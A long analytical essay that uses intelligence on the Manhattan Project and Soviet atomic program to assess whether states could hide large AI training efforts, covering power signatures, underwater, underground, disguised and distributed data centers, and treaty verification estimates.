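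Oak Ridge consumed about 0.9 percent of the electricity generated in the United States. Nichols overstated the share about sixteenfold in his autobiography, where he put it at one-seventh. Atomic Archive's history repeats the one-seventh figure, as does a sign at the site, shown in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*.

The physicist Cameron Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked the claim against wartime records. Oak Ridge's electricity use peaked in August 1945, at about 200 million kilowatt-hours for the month:

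200 million kWh ÷ 744 hours ≈ 269 megawatts

American power plants generated about 22,700 million kilowatt-hours in an average month, so Oak Ridge's share was 0.9%. Nichols's figure, one-seventh of the country's electricity, would have required about 4,400 megawatts, but the site's power lines could deliver only 310.

Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional utility that supplied the site. The utility's capacity in August 1945 was 2,507 megawatts, and 310 megawatts is about an eighth of that.

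Oak Ridge used 0.9% of the country's power, not a seventh, so it would not have stood out in national statistics, especially while every other war industry was also expanding. This makes it weaker evidence that big secret programs are easy to spot. But the regional utility could hardly have overlooked a customer that needed an eighth of its capacity. A large AI data center is likewise much more conspicuous to its own utility than to someone reading national totals.

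### What Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union learned

Germany and Japan had little chance to see any of this. They had no satellites, and their aircraft couldn't photograph Tennessee or Washington State and get home. An agent on the ground would have found a fenced factory town in a country full of new war factories. Trains brought in enormous quantities of supplies, but so little came out that nobody could have identified the plant by its product.

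German officials also had little reason to look for a foreign bomb program. In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked in the Manhattan Project's intelligence section and later at the CIA, describes Germany's own atomic program as poorly coordinated and badly supported. Its scientists had not achieved a chain reaction when the war ended. Officials who doubted that anyone could build a bomb in time would probably not have made a list of signs to watch for.

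In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. This is one of the few cases in which researchers' silence was a good indicator of a secret program, because the field was tiny and everyone in it knew who should have been publishing.

Most of what the Soviets learned came from spies. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, separately gave them the design of the plutonium bomb, and others supplied plans of the Oak Ridge plants. In all, spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The first Soviet bomb copied the American design. William Burr (2009) of the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, estimates that this spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

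Lowenhaupt recounts that when German scientists returned from the Soviet Union in 1955, CIA analysts found their mathematics of uranium separation strangely easy to follow, because the symbols and formulas came from Fuchs's wartime papers.

### The uranium mines of East Germany

The Soviet program left its largest early trace outside the Soviet Union. Soviet officials began searching for uranium in Saxony, in occupied East Germany, in September 1945. The mining company was named Wismut, German for the metal bismuth, as cover. By its own account, Wismut produced only 17.2 tons of uranium in 1946, but by 1950–51 it had around 200,000 employees.

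The mining was too extensive to hide behind the name in a country people could still leave. Workers fled to the western zones and described what they had been digging for. The world had known about the mines for four years when Time reported on a British study of them. The British estimated the workforce at 300,000, 50% more than the company's figure.

Western analysts tried to work out how many bombs the ore could support. In July 1949 Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, reported their estimate that the Soviet Union was obtaining 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, including 250 to 400 tons from Saxony. He wrote that the Soviets were hurriedly emptying the Saxon deposits and would probably exhaust them in about a year. A year or two later Wismut had 200,000 people on its payroll, which suggests that the analysts had badly underestimated the mines.

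### Calcium from Bitterfeld

A better clue came in December 1946, when an engineer from Bitterfeld, in East Germany, told American officials in Berlin that his chemical plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt explains in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that this excited the analysts because German factories had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into metal for Germany's wartime atomic program, and the scientists who ran that work were now in Russia.

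By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the report and put the Soviet order at 30 tons a month. The analysts then checked whether any other use could explain so large an order. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of less pure calcium for radio tubes, and some 20 tons of calcium alloys, mainly for railway bearings. American companies made only 3 to 5 tons a year for non-atomic uses. The Soviet order also required the plant to distill the calcium to a purity German industry had never needed, because traces of boron and similar elements would stop a nuclear reaction.

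Other evidence showed that the calcium was going to Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. A scientist who had been to Russia for a job interview said German specialists were producing uranium there. A source inside the Bitterfeld plant then provided shipping records for three rail cars of calcium that left for Elektrostal on July 26, 1947. An American laboratory tested samples and found the calcium pure enough for US reactors.

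Thirty tons of calcium could produce about 60 tons of uranium metal, so the analysts could also estimate the program's size from this one ingredient. In June 1947 they inferred that the Soviets were planning two plutonium reactors with a combined output of 500 megawatts of heat. The first production reactor had an output of 100 megawatts, but the total had reached perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s.

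### Why the forecast was years late

The same analysts did much worse at predicting when the Soviets would have a bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the forecasts:

| Date of estimate | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
| --- | --- |
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
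| August 24, 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| Actual test | August 29, 1949 |

An interagency estimate in July 1949, six weeks before the first Soviet atomic test, also gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. Steury writes that the forecasts became "more precise but less accurate" as the analysts worked on them.

The analysts' main mistake was underestimating the Soviet supply of uranium ore. They trusted prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium, over the evidence from calcium deliveries. By mid-1949 the Soviets had received enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the ore estimate implied that they probably had only 850 tons and at most 1,320. This gap should have made the analysts doubt the ore estimate. Instead, they scaled down their estimate of the reactors. The Soviets were already mining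 deposits in the Urals that the West didn't know about.

The analysts also got the starting date wrong. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had, at best, reached the stage the Americans reached in December 1942, when the first small American reactor started up. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months later, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and called the result, January 1950, the absolute lower limit for a Soviet bomb.

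The first Soviet reactor started on Christmas Day 1946. Adding 31 months to that date gives late July 1949, only a month before the real test. With the right starting date, American experience would therefore have predicted the time from reactor to test well, although Steury argues that it offered no valid timeline for the Soviet program. The close match may be partly luck, since stolen designs sped up the Soviet work while poor ore slowed it.

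The analysts also watched for the wrong kind of reactor. A plutonium reactor needs a material to slow its neutrons, usually graphite or heavy water. Arneson wrote in July 1949 that there was definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water program, and "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. If the Soviets used only heavy water, they couldn't have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. But they had chosen graphite because it was quicker, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains. Lowenhaupt later realized that the strict purity requirements for the calcium fitted a graphite reactor better, since heavy-water reactors tolerate more impurities.

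The West had reasonably good warning of the Soviet bomb. It recognized the Soviet program more than two years before the test, but its leaders thought they probably had until 1953. The warning was useful despite the wrong date. According to Lowenhaupt, early findings about the German scientists encouraged the US Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test two years before anyone expected one.

### How the test came to light

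The Air Force's detection system had been operating routinely only since the spring of 1949. On September 3, five days after the test, a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch radioactive dust, and technicians found traces on them. Burr notes that this was the system's 112th alert and that natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111.

More flights collected samples, and laboratories identified the source as a plutonium bomb. Analysts traced the air mass backward and dated the explosion to between August 27 and 30. President Truman announced the discovery on September 23, which probably astonished Soviet leaders, who had hoped to keep the test secret. Three days earlier, a CIA office unaware of this work had issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

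Once the analysts knew the result, they could correct their assessment of the plants. In its *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR*, the CIA inferred that the Soviets must have had a plutonium reactor running since about October 1948, although no observer had noticed it start.

### Measuring a uranium plant from a magazine photograph

The Soviets built their main atomic plants in ten closed cities that did not appear on maps. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes double fences, censored mail and a ban on flights overhead. In 1950 the 15 labor camps that supplied builders held about 100,000 prisoners. Officials tried not to assign prisoners who were close to release, and sent those they did assign to remote regions afterward.

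American analysts wanted photographs but had no safe way to get them. In the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls a proposal to fly a bomber from Iran across the Urals and ditch it beside an aircraft carrier in the Arctic. The secretary of state refused permission in December 1949.

British analysts had to work from limited evidence. By 1951 they had hundreds of intercepted letters from German scientists in Russia. The censors had removed anything technical, so one group wrote mostly about the weather. The analysts compared its letters with Soviet weather charts and matched one man's account of a train journey to the timetables. This skilful work placed the group within 20 miles of Kyshtym, where a reactor had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, but it came two years after the bomb was tested.

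The most impressive measurement began with a picture of the Urals power grid's control room, published in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* in August 1958. On the wall was a diagram of the power stations and transmission lines. Censors had covered the names and meters. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt describes how his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once run a similar control room in Boston, deciphered the picture.

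Reeves first recognized a hydroelectric station by the way its lines connected. He then identified its neighbors from the number of generators at each station and the published lengths of new lines. He drew on 103 articles from Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs from balloons that had drifted over the region. Eight months later he concluded that the uranium plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk used 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and the images showed that his figure was about 10% too high.

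That is better than the accuracy Epoch AI claims for most of its data center estimates, but it took an expert most of a year and came almost ten years after the first Soviet bomb.

The plant separated uranium by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through fine membranes, and its output depended on its efficiency as well as its power use. Bukharin reports that in 1965 American analysts had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into such plants but were very uncertain about their efficiency, and therefore about how much bomb material the plants made.

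Meanwhile the Soviets were switching to centrifuges, which use far less electricity to separate uranium. In 1957 they opened a pilot centrifuge plant at Novouralsk, the closed city that the CIA called Verkh-Neyvinsk. This was the same site whose power Reeves measured so well. American intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely in 1964, the year the Soviets completed a full industrial centrifuge plant.

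This is the closest historical parallel to a secret gain in algorithmic efficiency, and measuring the power more carefully would not have revealed it.

By 1965 the United States had found every Soviet site that produced bomb material, but it had apparently missed several research institutes and factories that made non-nuclear parts, some of them in Moscow and other large cities. Those places had no distinctive cooling, power lines or fences.

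### How large a national AI project could be

In 2024 an advisory commission urged the US Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho, at Epoch AI, estimated what such a project could do if the government pooled the country's AI chips and spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program did at its peak. Apollo's share was 0.8%, which would be about $244 billion a year today.

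Berg and Ho estimated the project's compute in two ways. Three years of spending at Apollo's level would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Spending at the Manhattan Project's level would buy half that. Alternatively, if Nvidia's sales kept growing and the project took over most of the chips in the country, it would have about 27 million H100-equivalents. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, was possible by the end of 2027.

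They put the power needed at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand. This is probably too low, because they appear to have assumed that chips working at 40% of their peak speed draw only 40% of their full power. Chips in training draw close to full power most of the time. At full power, the figure would be about 18.5 gigawatts. The United States generates roughly 500 gigawatts on average, so the project would use 1.5% to 3.7% of the country's electricity, compared with 0.9% for Oak Ridge.

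Nobody could hide such a project, because its chips would provide more computing power than all the AI chips delivered worldwide by November 2025. Berg and Ho did not assume the project would be secret. They warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off its chip supply, and that scaling up requires experiments that money can't always speed up.

A secret program could be far smaller. At the prices Berg and Ho use, 100,000 H100s cost about $4.5 billion, or $5.6 billion with their allowance for other costs. That is less than 0.02% of US GDP, about a twentieth of the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. The table gives separate figures for the two sizes of AI project where the figures differ.

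| | Manhattan Project | Soviet atomic program | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 269 MW at Oak Ridge in August 1945 (Reed) | About 1,000 MW at the Verkh-Neyvinsk uranium plant in the late 1950s (Lowenhaupt) | 169 MW for 100,000 H100s; at least 7,400 MW for a national project (Berg and Ho) |
| Cost as a share of GDP | 0.4% in the peak year (Berg and Ho) | State secret | Under 0.02% in total for 100,000 H100s; 0.4% to 0.8% a year for a national project |
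| Workforce | About 125,000 (American Nuclear Society) | About 100,000 prisoners in the camps that supplied builders (Bukharin) and 200,000 employees in East German mining (Wismut) | Tens of thousands of experts worldwide by Scher's estimate, plus builders |
| Construction time | About a year from buying land at Oak Ridge to the first large plant drawing power | Two to three years from the start of the main plants to the test | Just over 4 months for xAI's Colossus (Berg and Ho); typically 18 to 30 months |
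| Scarce inputs | Uranium ore | Uranium ore, very pure calcium | Advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory |
| Civilian look-alikes | Other wartime factories | Power stations and mines, but almost nothing that used such pure calcium | Commercial data centers and cryptocurrency mines |

A data center with 100,000 H100s uses an amount of power comparable to wartime Oak Ridge, but it needs far less money and far fewer people, and it can be built faster.

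### Where the comparison fails

The calcium revealed the Soviet program because hardly anyone else wanted it. Thirty tons a month, or 360 tons a year, was at least 70 times what American companies made for all non-atomic uses. A secret program with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have had about 0.6% of the AI compute delivered worldwide by late 2025. Its chip order would look much like those of many cloud companies and would have no purity requirement to distinguish it.

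The commercial market also helps observers. Analysts know the total supply of Nvidia's chips far better than the CIA knew the supply of Soviet uranium, so they are less likely to make a mistake like the one about ore, except about chips a country makes for itself. Civilian nuclear power later gave bomb programs an innocent explanation for some of their equipment, and governments responded with international inspections. AI equipment has had civilian uses from the start, but no comparable inspections exist for it.

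AI also has no equivalent of the Soviet atomic test in August 1949. An atomic explosion in the open air scatters radioactive dust across oceans, where other countries can detect it. A finished training run produces no such signal, so outsiders mostly learn what a model can do when its owner chooses to show them.

Nuclear tests were an imperfect signal. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first. After the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, the Soviets moved theirs underground, and American analysts lost most of their evidence about new warheads. But the first Soviet test, in 1949, showed the Americans within weeks that their estimate of the Soviet program was off by four years. An equally bad estimate of a rival's AI program could last for years, because nothing would force analysts to revise it.

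The other great difference is that a trained model can be copied. Each bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, so analysts could use the ore supply to estimate the maximum number of bombs the Soviets might have. The 1948 forecast, quoted in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, put the maximum for 1955 at 20 bombs if the first came in 1953 and 50 if it came in 1950. The ore figures were wrong, but the reasoning was sound. The number of copies of a trained model has no such limit, although the number that can run at once does.

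Because an AI model can be copied, a spy can also gain more by stealing one than by stealing a bomb design. The Soviets had the American bomb design by 1945 but still needed four years, a mining industry and several new cities to make use of it. That gave Western agencies four years to notice the construction. Someone who steals a finished model needs only a few servers to run it, and those would fit in an ordinary office building.

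## Dispersed, underground, underwater and disguised data centers

A U-2 could photograph the Soviet Union's closed atomic cities because they were built in the open. A government that wanted to hide a data center from satellites could put it on the seabed or underground, house it in a building that looks like a factory, or divide it among many small sites. These choices change where the chips' heat goes and what an observer can see nearby, but they don't reduce the electricity the chips use or the heat they give off.

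### A data center on the seabed

James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser examined an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* An underwater data center consists of sealed capsules connected to the shore by a cable. Seawater carries away the heat, so the site has no cooling towers for analysts to count.

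Existing underwater data centers are small. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept a capsule on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, with 864 servers that drew 240 kilowatts. The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial sites, and its partly submerged one near Shanghai was operating at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts, at least 65 times as much as the Shanghai site was using.

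They don't consider power or cooling a serious obstacle. Submarine cables already carry gigawatts, and one of Microsoft's capsules used only 3% of its power for cooling. Maintenance is much harder because technicians have to raise the whole capsule to reach a broken part.

Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one every half hour, or about 4,700 in 100 days.

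Many interruptions don't require an immediate repair. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that operators keep spare machines and restart the run automatically. On the seabed, the spares would gradually run out. The site would lose 38% of its chips in 100 days if every interruption permanently disabled a server with eight chips, or about 4% if only one in ten did. The interruption rate alone doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

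Fewer than 1% of Microsoft's underwater servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. But these servers contained no AI chips, and the dry nitrogen that protected them would not prevent faults in optical links. Fixing those faults often requires someone to unplug or clean a connector. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a wealthy state could overcome these problems, by installing a lot of spare equipment and accepting a long delay.

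### Why construction at sea is easier to see than operation

Once an underwater site is running, it is hard to find. Its effect on the water temperature is roughly:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing)

In a calm lake, 150 megawatts of heat would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when the surface water mixes less with the water below. In most open coastal waters, currents would dilute the heat until the rise was smaller than the sea's natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C.

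The site's transformers would also hum. Teague and colleagues think an underwater microphone could pick up the hum from 5 to 20 kilometers away, though their estimate of the noise is very rough. A country's territorial waters extend about 22 kilometers from its coast, so a foreign agency would probably have to place the microphone inside them. The agency would also have to distinguish the hum from that of wind farms, pumping stations and ships' generators. An underwater drone with sonar could take a much clearer picture, but an alert navy would probably notice it.

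Analysts can watch the few dozen ships and shipyards capable of building the underwater site far more easily than they can search the world's coastal seabed. Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could make the capsules. About 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has switched off its transmitter.

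This method would miss a cable laid before anyone was watching, or one that looked like part of an ordinary commercial project. Repairs would give observers more chances to spot the site, because ships would have to keep returning to it. The cable also has to come ashore, where it needs about as large a power supply as a data center on land.

### Underground sites

Teague and colleagues think a government would be more likely to use a mine or an excavated cavern, mainly because technicians could walk in and make repairs. They argue this in a few sentences at the end of their study, without estimating the costs or testing any way of finding such a site. Their judgment is plausible but much less well supported than their analysis of the seabed.

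An underground site hides the data halls and the construction work inside them. But rock conducts heat far too slowly to absorb 130 megawatts for long, so the heat still has to leave through air shafts or in water, where a thermal satellite might detect it.

A site with its own generator wouldn't need a conspicuous power line. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so covert generation on this scale may be possible. But reactors turn only about a third of their heat into electricity. A reactor that supplied 170 megawatts would give off another 340 megawatts as waste heat, tripling the heat the operators had to hide.

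Digging also leaves evidence in the form of excavated rock. Halls covering 20,000 square meters and five meters high, enough for 100,000 H100-equivalents, would require removing 100,000 cubic meters of rock, or very roughly 10,000 truckloads. That much rock would stand out beside an isolated hill but not at a large working mine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that methods for detecting underground construction may not, on their own, distinguish a data center from anything else. The suspected tunnels at the Beijing military complex pose the same problem.

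Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to struggle with hidden sites that have strong security. They suggest using infrared images to choose which places to inspect and asking suppliers of specialized data center parts where their products went. Peter Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that governments may refuse to admit inspectors to military sites. Governments would have reasons to refuse even if the sites contained no AI chips, so a refusal would be weak evidence of a secret program.

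### Data centers disguised as factories

An ordinary industrial building may be the easiest disguise. Teague and colleagues note that equipment can arrive in normal shipments and workers can come and go without surprising anyone. The computers can also run at full speed, with normal maintenance. They concede that such a site may be easier to find than an underwater one once it is running, but think the easier construction probably makes up for this.

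There is little evidence on how well observers would detect such a disguise. The classifier that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample was tested on undisguised buildings, and it may not do as well on buildings altered to look like something else.

Analysts could check whether a supposed factory's shipments match its power use. For example, an aluminum smelter that drew 170 megawatts should produce about 100,000 tons of metal a year. If trains brought in no alumina and took out no metal, the site would not be a smelter. This test doesn't work for a site described as a cryptocurrency mine or a commercial data center, since neither ships a physical product.

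### Training over slow connections

A program could also divide its chips among sites too small to stand out. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between a developer who trains a model across several clusters and a community whose members contribute their own chips. A secret program would probably work like the single developer, but most of the public evidence on training over the ordinary internet comes from communities.

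Both have to cope with slow connections. In the simplest method, every site has its own copy of the model, and the sites exchange their changes after each step, as the chips in a single data center do:

time per exchange = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed

The 2 is there because each site both sends and receives. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 and a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the run needs some 235,000 of them, so training would take about 5,000 years.

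Developers have learned to exchange far less data. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant trained alone for 30 steps at a time, then sent only the largest changes in compressed form, using less than 1/146 of the usual data. Together, these savings reduce traffic more than 4,000-fold, which would shorten the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to a little over one.

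Training this way takes more compute, because copies of the model that train alone drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of the work. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, a run across 100 sites would need about 2.5 times as much compute as a single-site run, and a run across 10,000 would need six times as much.

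Trial-and-error training is easier to disperse because it consists largely of running the model. One project, INTELLECT-2, combined the output of more than 800 machines this way, according to Epoch AI.

### The largest dispersed run so far

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, appears to be the largest dispersed training run completed and made public. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion word fragments. According to the newsletter Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), about 20 participants each used eight Nvidia B200 chips. The result is broadly comparable to Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

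*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the run's compute as 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A data center with 100,000 H100s could do that in about three hours and twenty minutes.

Later projects have been smaller. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a model with 100 billion parameters, but his team stopped after about two days and used roughly 1/700 of Covenant-72B's compute. In July 2026 Avraham and colleagues reported a 40-day run by 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics chips. The run was 63% as efficient as training in a data center, but the model had only 8.6 billion parameters. *Teutonic-I 10B*, from dendriteholdings, is about the same size and came out of a competition on the network that hosted Covenant-72B.

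In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest dispersed training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. The dispersed runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs, and Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade, mainly because such projects would struggle to gather enough chips.

A government that already owned 100,000 chips wouldn't have this problem, so the small size of the public runs is weak evidence of what a government could do. But nobody has shown that the methods work with a hundred times as much compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if the methods keep scaling, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training by its physical traces.

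### Would a dispersed program be caught?

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty that would require governments to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The study simulates a developer who keeps every site below that limit, uses connections of 100 megabits a second and trains for up to two years. The last column shows how much compute an ordinary data center would need to produce an equally good model.

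| Compute used, after losses from dispersal | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent compute in one data center |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (about GPT-4's level) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The returns fall so sharply because small sites can't hold a large model, and a small model benefits less and less from extra training. The 4,706 sites would contain about 75,000 chips, which could do the equivalent work in about eight days if they were in one building and ran at 40% utilization. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so its estimate for the largest run is the least certain. Without the treaty, a secret program could use bigger sites and lose less efficiency.

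MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a distributed training operation would be very unlikely to stay secret while an AI pause treaty was in force. Governments would locate most of the world's AI chips at the start, leaving few for a secret program, and a dispersed program needs more chips than a centralized one. Technicians would have to visit every site, and any one of them could report the program. Inspectors who found one site might also find evidence leading to the others.

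The step about technicians is the weakest. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against companies and other private groups but gives them a low rating against states, because one country's program can't easily reach insiders in another. If each technician looks after about ten sites, roughly 500 people maintain the largest network in the table. By Grimes's formula, the chance of a leak within two years is then 0.4% at his low rate and 21% at his high one. A technician who wanted to talk might know only that there were computers in ten small rooms.

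Counting chips is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on anyone's courage. But no treaty requires it, and on the order of a million chips may be unaccounted for today, many times more than the largest network in the table would need. Monitoring internet traffic wouldn't help much either, because most of it is encrypted and Rahman finds that each site could need less bandwidth than an average American home connection provides.

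Rahman recommends that regulators count a cluster's memory as well as its speed when deciding whether it must register. That would force a dispersed program to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, which means more purchases, staff and places to inspect. Rahman doesn't expect any single measure to defeat a determined state.

The table compares the four options for a program that wants to train a large model.

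| Option | Signature it reduces | Cost | Traces that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underwater | Visible buildings and cooling equipment | Very difficult repairs, a lot of spare equipment, long delays | Work at shipyards, cable ships, repair visits, power supply on shore |
| Underground | Visible buildings and construction inside them | Excavation and ventilation; Teague and colleagues give no estimate | Digging, waste heat, power lines or a generator, deliveries |
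| Disguised as a factory | The building's apparent purpose | Probably little loss of speed or reliability | Power use, waste heat, missing raw materials and products, staff |
| Many small sites | Heat, cooling and power use at each site | About three times the hardware cost at 10^25 FLOP, rising steeply for larger runs; a weaker model | Chip purchases, payments, technicians, evidence at any site that inspectors find |

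## Whether a secret state program could escape warning

A government can hide a data center more easily than a company can, because it controls military land and can order utilities, suppliers and staff to keep quiet. Many researchers still doubt that a government could build a decisive AI system without its rivals noticing in time. "Decisive" here means good enough to give its owner a large and lasting advantage. The argument has four premises:

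1. A decisive program needs a very large amount of compute.
2. That much compute leaves signatures.
3. Rival governments collect the signatures and interpret them correctly.
4. They do so early enough to act.

All four premises have to hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it do, the conclusion has only a 66% chance of being true. The premises also depend on one another, since a program that needs less compute leaves fainter signatures, which take longer to interpret.

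### Whether a decisive program needs that much compute

The best support for the first premise is that compute explains most of the best models' performance, 80% to 90% by Mertens and colleagues' estimate. To overtake rivals that have millions of chips, a government will probably need a great many of its own.

Research into better methods needs far fewer chips. In a post on how states might cheat on an AI treaty, a researcher at MIRI cites early work which found that developers had discovered and tested about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A government could run a laboratory of that size in an ordinary office, where satellites would not detect it. It could also steal a finished model instead of training one.

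Neither shortcut easily puts a program ahead. Many methods need a large test before anyone knows whether they work at scale, and a stolen model only brings the thief to where the victim was on the day of the theft. The thief still needs chips to improve the model or to run enough copies to matter. The premise is therefore fairly strong for a program that aims to lead the world, but much weaker for one that aims only to reach a fixed level of danger.

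### How large a site a state could hide

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives one of the more confident published judgments about which sites could be detected. Aaron Scher and his co-authors consider sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, and think intelligence agencies could probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

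They base this mainly on electricity use. A large site needs transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would be visible too. Once analysts know which places draw unusual amounts of power, inspectors can visit them all, including every aluminum smelter. Scher and his co-authors rate satellites and power monitoring as very useful for international checks at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above. At 1,000, they rate satellites as only somewhat useful and give power monitoring no role, so the search depends much more on sales records, inspections and informants.

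These ratings are expert judgments, and nobody has tested them against a government trying to hide a program. Many of the methods also assume a treaty that gives inspectors access. The draft calls it a significant challenge to assure one country that another has no secret project.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They agree that a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but write that even at that size, nobody can rule one out with full confidence. They point out that about a million chips may be unaccounted for, and that there is no public information about what intelligence agencies can do when they combine their methods.

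The two judgments are compatible. If agencies have an 80% chance of finding a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, they can probably find one, but they can't rule out that one exists. The disagreement is over how much assurance a government needs. An 80% chance might be enough for an agency deciding where to point its satellites, but a president about to halt his own country's AI program would need more.

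*Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 National Academies study, considers a reactor that could make enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year. The reactor would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, which the study judges infrared satellites would detect even if the state somehow hid the reactor itself. A site with 100,000 H100 chips gives off about 170 megawatts. Large single AI sites can therefore be detected too, but a plutonium reactor has few civilian look-alikes, while the signatures of an AI site often don't distinguish a secret program from an ordinary one.

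### AI 2040 and the chips China might hide

The most detailed public attempt to estimate how much compute a state could hide accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario describes Plan A, a course of action that the group recommends but doesn't predict anyone will follow. Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, then find the existing ones and move them to data centers that each side can audit. This lets them delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

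A passage on how China might cheat, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. If both sides plan competently, China could acquire an estimated 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for detection. In the scenario's covert-project branch, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

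Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives a simpler estimate in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and China might have hidden the other 1.5%. That would be 3 million of the 200 million chips, slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so the figure makes more sense for cautious planning than as a best guess.

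For comparison, the MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would be missed under MIRI's treaty, and adds that nobody knows. The AI Futures Project also admits substantial uncertainty, and says its own team members had different intuitions about covert projects. All these numbers are informed guesses, but they are useful because they show what each side in the argument would have to believe.

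Unambiguous evidence is also a demanding standard. The United States might strongly suspect a violation long before it had proof, and governments have often acted on less than proof.

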